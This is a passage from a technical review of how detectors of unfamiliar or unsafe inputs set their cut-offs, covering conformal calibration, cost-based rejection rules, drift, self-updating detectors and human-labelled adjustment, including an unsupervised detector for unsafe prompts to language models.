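| 0.3 above the calibrated value | 98% | 43% |

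The calibrated cut-off was the best of the three, but its guarantee covers only familiar trajectories. The filter's 95% recognition rate for unsafe states depends on the choice of score. When Seo and colleagues instead used the estimated density of the predicted state as the score, calibrated on the same data, the filter recognised only 56% of unsafe states.

In another simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Over 1,000 trials, it failed in 41% without a filter, in 30% with a filter that ignored the world model's uncertainty, and in 20% with the calibrated filter. The calibrated filter overrode 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the other filter, and left the task unfinished in 8% of trials, compared with 1%.

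Seo and colleagues say that their guarantee covers the detection of unfamiliar steps, not the robot's overall safety. It also assumes that new trajectories come from the same distribution as the calibration ones. A filter that overrides 38% of actions changes the robot's trajectories, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the filtered robot.

### A language-model detector that still needs a cut-off

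*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., September 2026) proposes detectors for unsafe inputs to language models. The detectors learn from safe examples only and treat any input unlike those examples as suspicious.

The difficulty is that a language model represents an input by thousands of activations, about 4,096 in some of the models they tested. Chen and colleagues convert these into a longer but mostly empty list with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe activations with few active features. A typical input activates about 100 of 16,384 features, and similar inputs activate much the same ones. The simpler of their two detectors works as follows:

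1. Group the safe inputs into clusters by their features.
2. Keep only the features that are most often active across the safe inputs.
3. For a new input, find the nearest cluster centre.
4. Add up the absolute differences from that centre over the kept features, and use the total as the score.

On LLaMA3-8B, this detector had an AUROC of 93.7%, compared with 91.3% for Mahalanobis distance and 97.2% for a classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples. On the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B, its AUROC was only 76.2%. Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of safe examples needed to learn such a detector. This number grows linearly with the number of features active in a neighbourhood but only logarithmically with the total number of features, which helps explain why the score can work in so many dimensions.

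Their algorithms take the cut-off τ as given, and their main results are AUROCs and detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate. They also describe calibration that uses a small labelled set, less than 1% of the data, to adjust the scores in each cluster, because unsafe inputs concentrate in a few clusters. This calibration improves the scores by tuning them on sample outliers, but it does not choose τ.

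Conformal calibration could supply the missing cut-off, and its guarantee would hold for any number of features. The developer would score safe prompts not used in the clustering or the adjustment. A service that receives a million safe prompts a day would have 50,000 false alarms a day at a 5% false-alarm rate, so its target might be 0.1%, or 1,000 a day. With 999 calibration prompts, the cut-off is the highest score, and the realised rate follows Beta(1, 999), whose standard deviation is about equal to its mean. One calibration set in 20 would lead to about 3,000 or more false alarms a day. With 99,999 prompts, the cut-off is the 100th highest score, and 95% of calibration sets would lead to between about 810 and 1,210 false alarms a day.

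Prompts from the same conversation depend on each other, so 99,999 prompts from a few hundred long conversations would give a much weaker guarantee. The developer could instead score each conversation by its most unusual prompt and calibrate on whole conversations. A target of 0.1% would then mean that, on average, at most one safe conversation in 1,000 sets off an alarm.

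## Cut-offs derived from costs and from the classifier's own errors

Developers can use conformal calibration to achieve a chosen false-alarm rate, but it doesn't help them choose between 5% and 0.1%. Decision theory provides a basis for that choice, which is to reject an input when the expected cost of using the prediction is higher than that of refusing it. The developer specifies these costs and calculates the cut-off from them.

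### Chow's rule

C. Chow published the rule for ordinary classification in 1970. Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a refusal costs c and a correct label costs nothing. If the most probable label has probability p, using it costs 1 − p on average. The classifier should therefore refuse to label the input if

1 − p > c

The left-hand side is the simple score from the apple example. If a wrong label costs a company 20 times as much as having a person check the picture, c is 0.05. The apple scores 0.45, which is above c, so a person checks it. The dog scores 0.02 and keeps its label. The rule doesn't require a calibration set or outliers.

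The cost-based rule needs accurate probabilities. Suppose the classifier gives its top label a probability of 0.97 for a large group of pictures but labels only 90% of them correctly. The rule accepts them all at an average cost of 0.10, twice the cost of a check. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) lists this reliance on calibrated probabilities as a limitation of scores based on a classifier's outputs. The rule doesn't work with ODIN's confidences, because they all lie close to 1/N.

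Chow's rule also assumes that every input is in-distribution, so it accepts a wolf that the classifier labels "dog" with a probability of 0.99. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* that it can be best to reject an input whose label is nearly certain, if outliers are much more likely than in-distribution data to look like it.

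### Weighing missed outliers against false alarms

Now suppose that the only question is whether an input is OOD. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be its densities under the two sources, and π the share of OOD inputs. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is OOD is

π·p_out(x) / (π·p_out(x) + (1 − π)·p_in(x))

Accepting x costs a miss if it is OOD, and rejecting it costs a false alarm if it isn't. Comparing the two expected costs gives the rule: reject x if

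p_out(x) / p_in(x) > (1 − π) × false-alarm cost / (π × miss cost)

If a miss costs as much as 50 false alarms, the cut-off on this ratio is 1.98 when 1% of inputs are OOD and about 20 when 0.1% are. Two teams with the same network, score and costs therefore need different cut-offs if OOD inputs are rarer for one of them.

Suppose, for example, that scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for in-distribution inputs and mean 3 for OOD inputs. The density ratio at score s is then e^(3s − 4.5), so the two cut-offs correspond to scores of 1.73 and 2.50. The table shows the results for 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD.

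| Cut-off on the score | False alarms | Missed outliers | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accept everything) | 0 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 1.64 (accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs) | 4,995 | 9 | 5,430 |
| 1.73 (best if 1% are OOD) | 4,200 | 10 | 4,710 |
| 2.50 (best if 0.1% are OOD) | 620 | 31 | 2,160 |

The customary 95% cut-off costs more here than having no detector at all, although the score has an AUROC of about 98%.

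The calculation depends on the costs, π and the outliers' density, none of which in-distribution data can provide. GROOD's Neyman–Pearson rule uses the same ratio, with a target false-alarm rate in place of the costs and π.

### Why the best rule needs two scores

A deployed classifier can fail by mislabelling a familiar input or by labelling an outlier. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, worked out the best rule for both problems together. They assign a cost ε₁ to refusing an in-distribution input, ε₂ to labelling an outlier and ε₃ to correctly refusing an outlier. Let r(x) be the expected cost of the best label if x is in-distribution, and g(x) the density ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x). The best rule is to reject x if

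r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) · π/(1 − π) · g(x) > ε₁

When π is zero, the second term disappears and the result is Chow's rule. Dropping the first term instead gives the rule for outliers alone.

Suppose a refusal costs 1 for an in-distribution input and nothing for an outlier, a wrong label costs 20, labelling an outlier costs 50, and 1% of inputs are OOD. The multiplier on the density ratio g(x) is then 0.505. If an image's top label has a probability of 0.97 and its density ratio is 1, Chow's rule accepts it because the error probability of 0.03 is below the cut-off of 0.05. The outlier rule also accepts it because the density ratio is below that rule's cut-off of 1.98. But the best decision is to reject the image, because the expected costs of the two kinds of error, 0.6 and 0.505, add up to more than the refusal cost of 1.

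Developers may struggle to put all these costs in the same units, so Franc and colleagues offer two alternatives. One sets a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum detection rate, then minimises the cost of wrong labels among the accepted in-distribution inputs, and it doesn't depend on π. The other replaces the minimum detection rate with a minimum for the share of accepted inputs that are in-distribution, which does require π. The best score in both cases is again r(x) + μ·g(x), but the costs no longer determine the weight μ or the cut-off, so the developer has to search for both on validation data that includes outliers.

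Franc and colleagues constructed an artificial example in which combining two scores works better than using either alone. It has three overlapping classes, with the outliers in the middle of one of them. Each rule had to accept at least 70% of in-distribution inputs and at most 20% of outliers. With g(x) alone, which tied for the highest AUROC, the classifier mislabelled 15.7% of the accepted in-distribution inputs. No cut-off on r(x) alone met both requirements. With the best weighted sum of the two scores, the error rate was 13.3%.

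The gains on real images were much smaller. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 outliers, the error rate on accepted images was 0.676% using the highest class probability, 0.665% using the nearest-neighbour distance and 0.652% using both. These rates differ by one or two mistakes per 10,000 accepted images. The evaluation also favoured the combination, because it picks the best weight on the test data and each single score is a special case of the weighted sum.

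### Plugging in estimates

Narasimhan and colleagues independently derived a rule of the same form. They interpret it as Chow's rule with a confidence requirement that varies by input. With the costs in the example above, the required confidence is 95% when g(x) is 0 and 97.5% when it is 1. No confidence is high enough when g(x) is above 1.98.

In one version, the user states how bad it is to label an outlier compared with mislabelling an ordinary input, and what share of all inputs the system may reject. The one remaining parameter is then tuned until the system rejects that share. This suits a team that can check a fixed number of rejected pictures a day.

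The method is called a plug-in because it puts estimates in place of the unknown r(x) and g(x). With only in-distribution data, the developer uses the highest class probability to estimate r(x) and any existing OOD score to estimate g(x). Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the errors in these two estimates limit the method's extra cost over the best rule. However, an OOD score is not a density ratio, and the developer can't measure how far it is from one using in-distribution data.

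The second version also uses unlabelled inputs collected during deployment, a mixture of in-distribution and OOD inputs. It works as follows:

1. Train the classifier with an extra output that distinguishes in-distribution training images from images in the mixture. This output gives an estimate of h(x), the mixture's density divided by p_in(x).
2. Average h(x) over images that are certainly in-distribution. Where outliers never occur, h(x) equals 1 − π, so the average gives π, the share of outliers in the mixture.
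3. Calculate g(x) = (h(x) − (1 − π)) / π.
4. Put the estimates into the rule.

The division in step 3 magnifies errors when outliers are rare. If outliers make up 10% of the mixture, an error of 0.05 in h(x) becomes an error of 0.5 in g(x). If they make up 0.1%, the same error becomes 50, more than twice the cut-off of 20 in the earlier example.

Narasimhan and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-100 classifiers, with equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD test images. They plotted the average cost of the accepted inputs against the share rejected and measured the area under the curve, so a smaller area is better. In the table, SIRC is an earlier method that multiplies the two scores instead of adding them. SIRC and the plug-in without a mixture use the same OOD score, which measures how far an image's features lie from the main directions of variation in the training data.

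| Outliers | Highest probability | SIRC | Plug-in, in-distribution data only | Plug-in, mixture with the same outliers | Plug-in, mixture with other outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.307 | 0.258 | 0.205 | 0.221 | 0.289 |
| Places365 scenes | 0.338 | 0.333 | 0.324 | 0.199 | 0.305 |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.321 | 0.215 | 0.187 |
| Textures | 0.344 | 0.311 | 0.264 | 0.218 | 0.249 |

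The mixture helps most reliably when its outliers come from the same source as later ones. With random internet pictures in the mixture instead, the method was hardly better on house numbers than the highest probability alone. (That mixture was 90% outliers, compared with 10% in the matching one, which may explain its good result on LSUN.)

On ImageNet, a plug-in with the same OOD score had the best result on five of eight outlier sets. A second plug-in, which used the total size of an image's features as its OOD score, did worse than the highest-probability rule on all eight. The best rule can therefore do worse than a rule that ignores outliers if its estimate of g(x) is poor.

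### A test from 2026

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested the plug-in on other networks with a measure that counts an accepted outlier and an accepted mistake equally, and the plug-in's advantage largely disappeared. On CIFAR-100 with similar outliers, the area under the curve was 0.203 for the highest probability and 0.203 or 0.199 for the plug-in, depending on the OOD score. On ImageNet, it was 0.241 for the highest probability and 0.244 or 0.245 for the plug-in.

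Li and colleagues propose two cut-offs, one on a failure score and one on an OOD score, and accept an input only if it passes both. This rule is easier to explain to a user than a weighted sum, but it would accept the picture in the earlier example, which narrowly passes each test. They report that two cut-offs consistently beat one. On their main measure, two can't do worse, because the measure uses the best pair of cut-offs on the test data, and setting one cut-off so that it rejects nothing gives the same result as using the other alone.

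In a fairer test, the cut-offs were chosen with CIFAR-10 images as outliers and then applied to handwritten digits. The measure was F1, here the harmonic mean of the share of accepted inputs that the system labels correctly and the share of in-distribution inputs that it both accepts and labels correctly.

| Scores used | F1 with cut-offs chosen on CIFAR-10 outliers | F1 with the best cut-offs for digits |
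|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The second cut-off raised F1 by about one point, but tuning on the wrong outliers lowered it by about six. The tuned pair required a confidence of 93%, while the best pair for digits required only 37%. Using two scores doesn't remove the problem of tuning on sample outliers, and it means that two cut-offs can be set wrongly instead of one.

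### Rejecting errors instead of outliers

Suppose a wrong answer does the same harm whether the input is a mislabelled dog or an apple, and a refusal does c times as much harm as a wrong answer. Franc and colleagues' rule then reduces to rejecting any input whose total probability of a wrong answer is above c. The developer no longer has to decide where "in-distribution" ends, which amounts to defining OOD by competence, the third definition given at the start.

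Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue for this definition in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. No step clearly marks where OOD begins. But each of the classifier's predictions is either right or wrong, so a researcher with labelled data can check directly whether a detector rejects the wrong ones.

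The definition also affects how developers should build a detector. One method in the study draws a box around each class's training features and rejects anything outside the boxes, so it has no cut-off to tune. The classifier mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a few of these can greatly enlarge a box. Leaving such images out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. For the detectors that do need a cut-off, the study used the one with the best F1 and did not settle how to choose a cut-off in practice.

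In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) score the training images that the classifier labels correctly and set the cut-off so that 95% or 99% of them pass. They then count how many correct predictions the detector rejects and how many wrong ones it accepts on new images. They test this on 45 ImageNet classifiers and eight test sets, four of which contain only classes absent from the training data.

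No newer score consistently beat the highest class probability by a significant margin. On one network, VGG19, the average error rate with the 99% cut-off was 31.8% for the highest probability and 33.7% for ReAct. With the 95% cut-off, the rates were 21.8% and 21.2%. Changing the cut-off affected the error rate far more than changing the score did, and it also reversed the ranking of the two scores. The stricter 95% cut-off probably did better because at least half of the test sets contained no inputs that should be accepted. In a system with few outliers, the 99% cut-off might well be better.

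The cut-off also comes from the network's training images, so it probably rejects more than 5% of correct predictions on new images. Using held-out images would fix this. If a developer applied conformal calibration to the held-out images that the classifier labels correctly, the guarantee would apply to the share of correct in-distribution predictions that the detector rejects.

*Know When to Abstain* proposes a score that fits this definition. The score compares how likely an input is among the model's correct predictions with how likely it is among the wrong ones, and does not treat outliers separately. The earlier cost formula still applies if π stands for the share of wrong predictions.

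### Correct by luck

A classifier might label a sketch of a dog correctly only by luck. Shafaei and colleagues point out that a network's behaviour on OOD inputs may be unpredictable without a guarantee about how it extrapolates. They conclude that a reliable system should check whether it can process an input before using the prediction. At the strongest brightness setting above, an error-based evaluation rewards a detector for accepting the 38% of images that the classifier labels correctly, even if nothing distinguishes them from the 62% it gets wrong.

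This objection applies more to the evaluation than to the cost rule, which depends on the probability of an error rather than the outcome of a single guess. If the detector can't tell these images apart, each has a 62% chance of being wrong, and the rule rejects them all whenever a refusal costs less than 0.62. Estimating that probability is harder. A developer can measure it for changes such as brightness by testing them, but can't test a change that nobody has anticipated. That is a good reason for a hospital to reject all unfamiliar scans, even if the network would have classified most of them correctly.

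*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that common detectors test whether an input produces unusual features or a low-confidence prediction, when they should determine whether it comes from a different distribution. This is nearly the opposite of Guérin and colleagues' complaint.

Defining OOD by a model's errors also ties the cut-off to that model. A retrained network makes different mistakes, so the developer has to set the cut-off again even if the inputs haven't changed. Some models are never exactly right, so for them the definition needs an error tolerance. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of vision-based aircraft landing, describes the model's scope as the inputs on which it is acceptably accurate. For a network that estimates a runway's position, someone must first decide how many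 metres of error are acceptable.

### Abstaining near the cut-off

Cost-based rules usually need labels, either to check the classifier's probabilities or to count its errors, but anomaly detectors often have none. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection* (Perini and Davis, 2023) proposes a rule that works without labels and lets a detector pass an input to a person when it can't reliably classify the input as normal or anomalous.

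The developer first supplies γ, the expected share of anomalies, and sets the ordinary cut-off so that this share of the n training scores lies above it. Another training set from the same source would have given a slightly different cut-off. For a new input, let ψ be the share of training scores no higher than its own. The estimated chance that a detector with a fresh training set would flag the input is

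Pr(B > n(1 − γ)), where B ~ Binomial(n, (1 + nψ)/(2 + n))

The detector abstains unless this chance is extremely close to 0 or 1, which in the experiments meant within e^(−32), or about 1 in 80 trillion.

With 1,000 training scores and a γ of 5%, the detector abstains on inputs that rank between roughly the top 1.4% and the top 12%. With 10,000 training scores, the band narrows to about 3% of inputs. A very unusual input falls outside this band because every resampled detector would classify it as an anomaly.

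Perini and Davis tested the rule with 12 detectors on 34 data sets. They set the cost of either kind of error at 1 and the cost of abstaining at γ. The average cost was 19% lower than without abstaining and 0.6% higher than with a band chosen using the true labels. The rule abstained on 12.9% of inputs, and the band chosen using the labels abstained on 11.4%.

Unlike Chow's rule, this one ignores costs, so the band stays the same however expensive a person's time is. The rule also allows only for chance variation in the training scores, not for a wrong value of γ. Suppose a developer sets γ to 5% when the true share of anomalies is 1%. With 10,000 training scores, the detector flags about 3.5% of inputs without abstaining, and at least 70% of those alarms are false. More training data would make the detector abstain less often but wouldn't correct its cut-off.

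## Keeping a cut-off valid after deployment

Most of these cut-offs also assume that in-distribution inputs won't change after deployment, but they often do. For example, a hospital may replace its scanner, or users of a food app may buy phones with better cameras. Researchers call this drift. It means new inputs are not exchangeable with the calibration set, so the guarantee behind conformal p-values no longer holds.

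Drift, like an error in a fitted model, does more harm when a score adds up many features. If a chi-square cut-off is set for a 5% false-alarm rate on 512 Gaussian features, a 5% rise in the variance of every feature raises that rate to about 20%. With two features, the same change raises it only to 5.8%.

Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured false-alarm rates in 96 settings, which combined image, text and document data with several kinds of network. The detectors scored each input by its distance to the nearest stored training examples. The cut-offs were meant to give a false-alarm rate of 10%, but the actual rate averaged 19.4%. On 100,000 in-distribution inputs, that is 9,400 extra false alarms.

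The paper is a July 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher. Its "drift" is a difference between training and test data, not between earlier and later inputs, so part of the excess may come from the effect Maciejewski and colleagues found, in which a network places its own training pictures unusually close to the class means. A developer who calibrated on held-out data might see a smaller error. When Balachandran set cut-offs on held-out test data, they gave almost exactly 10%.

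Shifting the old scores to a new centre achieved nothing, because the spread of the features had changed but their averages had not. Correcting both the averages and the spread closed about 75% of the gap when Balachandran used the true values, but only about 38% when he estimated them from the incoming data.

### When the mix of classes changes

A single cut-off rejects some classes more often than others, so the false-alarm rate can also change when the mix of classes changes, even if each class looks the same as before. If a food app's detector rejects soup more often than salad, its false-alarm rate goes up in winter, when users photograph more soup and less salad.

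*Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* measured how much false-alarm rates differ between classes. It grouped inputs by the class the classifier assigned and based the score on the largest logit. With a single cut-off set for a 5% false-alarm rate overall, a CIFAR-10 detector rejected between 2.5% and 8.8% of the inputs in each group. For an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes, the range was 0% to 27%.

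The remedy is to give each predicted class its own cut-off, set so that 95% of the inputs in that group pass. The CIFAR-10 rates then all lay between 5.0% and 5.1%. Even with 1,000 calibration pictures per class, chance alone would spread the rates on fresh pictures by about 0.7 percentage points, so the study probably measured them on the same pictures that set the cut-offs. The wide range under a single cut-off is still good evidence of the problem.

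With the same score, class-wise cut-offs raised the average share of outliers missed from 39% to 42% on the CIFAR-10 network and from 57% to 65% on ImageNet, but lowered it from 73% to 71% on a CIFAR-100 network.

The correction is also approximate, because the detector has only the predicted class, not the true one. Suppose 5% of the pictures the classifier labels "dog" are really cats, and the "dog" cut-off rejects 4% of the true dogs and 24% of the mislabelled cats, or 5% of the group overall. If cats become five times as common, mislabelled cats make up 21% of the group and the overall rejection rate rises to about 8%.

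The study acknowledges that rare classes have too few examples to set a reliable cut-off. Class-wise cut-offs also don't help if the pictures within a class change, for example because a new camera blurs them all.

A developer can at least check whether the class mix has changed by counting predicted labels. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that choose from a list of options, such as possible topics for a news story. It used a chi-square test to compare the labels in each window of 50 inputs with their usual frequencies. The test detected 95% to 99% of the changes in class mix that detectors based on confidence or internal representations missed. The changes were large, though, with imbalances of 10 to 1 and 100 to 1.

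### Detectors that update themselves

Some detectors try to adapt to new data by storing examples as they arrive. One type keeps a dictionary of suspected outliers. It scores each input by comparing its similarity to the dictionary with its similarity to known in-distribution examples, and after each batch it adds the most unusual inputs to the dictionary. Nobody labels these inputs, so the detector relies on its own unverified predictions of which ones are outliers.

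Suppose the detector stores the most unusual 10% of every batch, and 1% of inputs are outliers. Even if it ranks every input correctly, nine in ten stored examples will be ordinary inputs. New inputs that resemble these examples then get higher scores, so the detector is more likely to store them too.

Balachandran models this process with one number, ρ, the share of the dictionary that consists of wrongly stored examples. After a batch in which the detector stores k inputs, w of them wrongly, and the dictionary then holds n examples,

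new ρ = old ρ + (k/n) · (w/k − old ρ)

The share therefore moves towards the error rate of the latest additions, and it moves more slowly as the dictionary grows. In the experiments this error rate rose with ρ along a nearly straight line:

expected w/k = a + bρ

The intercept a is the error rate with a clean dictionary, and b is the feedback slope. If b is below 1, ρ settles at a/(1 − b), capped at 1. If b is 1 or more and a is positive, mistakes eventually fill the whole dictionary, however small a is. The slope works like the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the average number of people each patient infects.

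Across 4.3 million stored inputs, the fit gave a = 0.048 and b = 0.947. Because the slope b is below 1, the feedback alone doesn't grow without limit, but it multiplies the intercept a by about 19, giving a long-run ρ of about 0.91. In streams where outliers arrive in clusters, more than 90% of the dictionary did consist of ordinary inputs.

That pooled fit does not show the large difference between streams with few outliers and streams with many. The last column below is calculated from the rounded coefficients.

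| Share of outliers in the stream | Error rate with a clean dictionary (a) | Feedback slope (b) | Long-run share wrongly stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 51% | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 17% | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.90 | 20% |

When outliers are rare, the detector fills its dictionary with ordinary inputs because the rule forces it to store something from every batch, and feedback hardly matters. Feedback is most damaging at 10% outliers, where it raises the share of mistakes from 17% to 74%. Forced storage is the bigger problem for most deployed systems, which see few outliers, although Balachandran emphasises feedback in the title and abstract.

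Updating on the wrong examples harms the detector's ranking of inputs as well as its cut-off. In bursty streams with at most 10% outliers, updating lowered the average AUROC by 0.163, and by 0.114 in a repeat with new random seeds. With 1% outliers, performance got worse in all 96 settings. At its original cut-off, the updated detector flagged almost nothing, so someone watching only the number of alarms might have thought it was working.

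Storing fewer examples reduced the damage but did not remove it. In a smaller test on 12 settings, the average loss was 0.08 when the detector stored 5% of each batch and 0.37 when it stored 50%.

Detectors that store the most ordinary-looking inputs as extra in-distribution examples lost only 0.026 in AUROC. When outliers are rare, this rule seldom stores one by mistake. The updates also had little room to help, since adding thousands of genuine in-distribution examples changed the AUROC by less than 0.005. Balachandran tested his own versions of two published designs on features he had rescaled beforehand, and updates might help more with other features.

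### Storing examples only on evidence from a frozen reserve

Balachandran's first remedy, WARDEN, stops the dictionary from influencing what enters it. The developer sets aside a reserve of in-distribution examples before deployment and never changes it. Each new input gets a conformal p-value based on the reserve, and the detector converts this into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 for in-distribution inputs:

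e = 0.1 · p^(−0.9)

A variant of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then selects which inputs to store. For batches of 64 and a target of at most 10% mistakes, it finds the largest k for which the k highest e-values are all at least 640/k, and stores those k inputs. Since k can't exceed 64, every stored input needs an e-value of at least 10, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006 or lower.

Few ordinary inputs have such low p-values, whatever the dictionary contains. With a reserve of 1,500 examples, Balachandran proves with 95% confidence that the detector wrongly stores at most 0.62 inputs per batch on average. In the main experiments, wrongly stored inputs never made up more than 11.1% of the dictionary.

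The rule is very cautious. With 1,500 reserve examples, the lowest possible p-value is 1/1,501, which gives an e-value of about 72. The detector therefore stores nothing from a batch unless at least nine inputs have extreme scores, so it cannot learn from outliers that arrive one at a time.

The limit on false alarms also applies when someone chooses the outliers deliberately, because it depends only on how ordinary inputs score. But the limit doesn't help the detector catch outliers that closely resemble ordinary inputs. When Balachandran moved the outliers' features towards those of reserve examples, the detection rate fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

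WARDEN has the same AUROC as the detector without updates, but only because it still ranks inputs by the original score. It uses the dictionary as a second test for rejecting inputs, and gives each test half of the allowed false-alarm rate. Adding the second test raised the detection rate by a median of zero, while halving the false-alarm rate allowed for the original score lowered it by a median of 11 percentage points. On this evidence, a developer would do better to leave the dictionary out.

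The remedy also assumes that the reserve still resembles current in-distribution inputs. It did in the experiments, because the reserve came from held-out test data. If the inputs drift, more of them will have low p-values, and the detector will store more of them by mistake.

### Correcting the quantile for contamination

The second remedy, CDC, deals with drift by setting the cut-off from recent inputs. These inputs have no labels and may include outliers (contamination). CDC leaves the outliers in and changes the share of recent inputs that the detector may reject.

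With π again the share of outliers, F the false-alarm rate and D the detection rate, the detector rejects this share of all inputs:

share rejected = (1 − π)F + πD

The last term can't be negative, so F is at most the share rejected divided by 1 − π. If the cut-off rejects a share α(1 − π) of recent inputs, F can't exceed α, whatever the outliers' scores are.

The developer doesn't know π and has to estimate it:

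1. Calculate p-values for the recent inputs from an old in-distribution reserve.
2. Count the p-values above 0.5. If nothing had changed, about half of in-distribution inputs would be above 0.5 and most outliers would be below it.
3. Estimate π as one minus twice the share above 0.5, and add a margin for sampling error.
4. Set the cut-off so that it rejects α(1 − π) of the recent inputs, less a second margin.

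Suppose a window of 4,000 inputs has 1,900 p-values above 0.5, so the estimate of π is 5%. With α at 10% and the margins set for a 5% chance of error, the estimate rises to 9.3% and the detector rejects the top 6.9% of the window.

Drift that makes ordinary inputs look more unusual lowers their p-values. This inflates CDC's estimate of π, the share of inputs that are outliers, and the resulting higher cut-off helps limit false alarms. The estimate can still be too low if many outliers have p-values above 0.5 and drift doesn't raise it enough to compensate. A developer who doesn't trust the estimate can assume a maximum π instead, and the false-alarm guarantee then holds as long as the true share is no higher.

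Balachandran tested CDC on 1,695 combinations of setting, stream and random seed in which drift had noticeably raised the false-alarm rate and at most 10% of inputs were outliers. CDC's false-alarm rate averaged 4.2% and peaked at 7.5%, below the 10% target. Its median detection rate was 67% of the best attainable rate, which was measured with a cut-off set on labelled current data. The median was 81% of that rate when 1% of inputs were outliers and 54% when 10% were.

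Much of this loss arises because the formula allows for every rejected input being a false alarm. In the example above, if 5% of inputs are outliers and the detector catches 80% of them, they account for 4 of the 6.9 percentage points, and the false-alarm rate is only about 3%. If 50% of inputs were outliers, the rule could reject at most 5% of inputs and therefore catch at most a tenth of the outliers.

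The proof requires a window of independent draws, which bursty streams don't provide, but CDC still met its target in all 840 tests on bursty streams. Balachandran also proves a version for inputs that arrive in independent blocks. However, with 4,000 inputs in blocks of up to 100, its margin is about 40 percentage points, far too large for a 10% target.

### Two explanations for the same data

Garov and Chaudhuri suggested that batches of unlabelled test inputs might help detectors get around the no-free-lunch theorems. Balachandran shows that they can't always do so if the in-distribution data may drift.

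Suppose a cut-off gave a false-alarm rate of 10% when the developer set it, and 14.5% of 100,000 recent inputs now score above it. There are two possible explanations:

- Nothing has drifted, but 5,000 of the inputs are outliers, all with scores above the cut-off. The other 95,000 are ordinary and 9,500 of them score above it, as expected, which makes 14,500 in total.
- There are no outliers. The ordinary inputs have drifted, and 14,500 of them now score above the old cut-off.

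Suppose also that the outliers' scores have the same distribution as those of the 9,500 high-scoring ordinary inputs. The full distribution of scores is then identical under both explanations, so any rule that uses only the old reserve and the unlabelled scores must treat the two cases alike.

If the second explanation is true, every rejection is a false alarm, so the detector may reject at most 10,000 inputs. It must therefore raise the cut-off until only 69% of the 14,500 high scores lie above it. If the first explanation is true, that cut-off catches only 69% of the outliers, while someone with labels would have kept the old cut-off and caught all of them.

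The general formula comes from the same calculation. Let u be the share of the high scores that lie above the new cut-off. Outliers make up π of the stream and high-scoring ordinary inputs make up α(1 − π), so the detector rejects u · (π + α(1 − π)) of all inputs. Under the second explanation this can't exceed α. Under the first, u is the detection rate. Therefore

detection rate ≤ α / (π + α(1 − π))

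| Share of outliers (π) | Highest detection rate, α = 10% | Highest detection rate, α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 50% |
| 5% | 69% | 17% |
| 10% | 53% | 9% |
| 50% | 18% | 2% |

Balachandran gives figures only for a 10% target. A stricter target makes the limit much lower because it permits fewer alarms from drift.

The 69% limit applies to this worst case, and real outliers may be much easier to tell apart. Balachandran warns against concluding from CDC's 67% that it is almost as good as any rule could be, since the outliers in the experiments were not of the worst kind and part of CDC's loss comes from its margins.

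A developer can get around the limit by ruling out one of the explanations. If the in-distribution data can't have drifted, the old cut-off remains valid. If the recent inputs contain no outliers, they can serve as a new calibration set. If outliers score far above anything drift could produce, the developer can place a cut-off between the two groups. But the developer can't confirm any of these assumptions from the unlabelled scores. The plug-in method of Narasimhan and colleagues also relies on an assumption when it estimates π from unlabelled inputs, namely that training images still represent the in-distribution ones.

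In this example, labelling a few inputs is enough to distinguish the two explanations with reasonable confidence. Among the inputs that score above the old cut-off, 34% are outliers under the first explanation and none are under the second. If the first explanation is true and a person checks ten of these inputs at random, the chance of finding no outliers is about 1.5%.

### Adjusting the cut-off with human labels

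Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, designed a system that collects labels continuously. They had medical scans in mind, where the serious mistake is to let an outlier through. The "false positives" of the title are accepted outliers, so the system controls the miss rate, and it tries to keep false alarms as low as that allows. It works as follows:

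1. Start with a cut-off so low that a person checks every input.
2. Ask a person to label every rejected input and a random 20% of accepted ones.
3. Use the labelled outliers to estimate the miss rate at each possible cut-off. An outlier found among the accepted inputs counts five times, because it stands for about five that got through.
4. Add a margin for chance, and raise the cut-off as far as possible while the total stays at or below 5%.

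Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that if the outliers' distribution doesn't change, then with high probability the miss rate stays within its limit at all times once the system has seen enough outliers. The margin has to account for the system checking its estimate after every input, and for earlier cut-offs having influenced which inputs received labels. The constants in the proof were too conservative, so the experiments used smaller ones, chosen by simulation, that the proof doesn't cover.

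In simulations, the system received about 354 outliers before it could accept any input without a check. That took 1,770 inputs when 20% were outliers and 14,167 when 2.5% were. At one outlier per 1,000 inputs, people would have to label roughly 354,000 inputs first.

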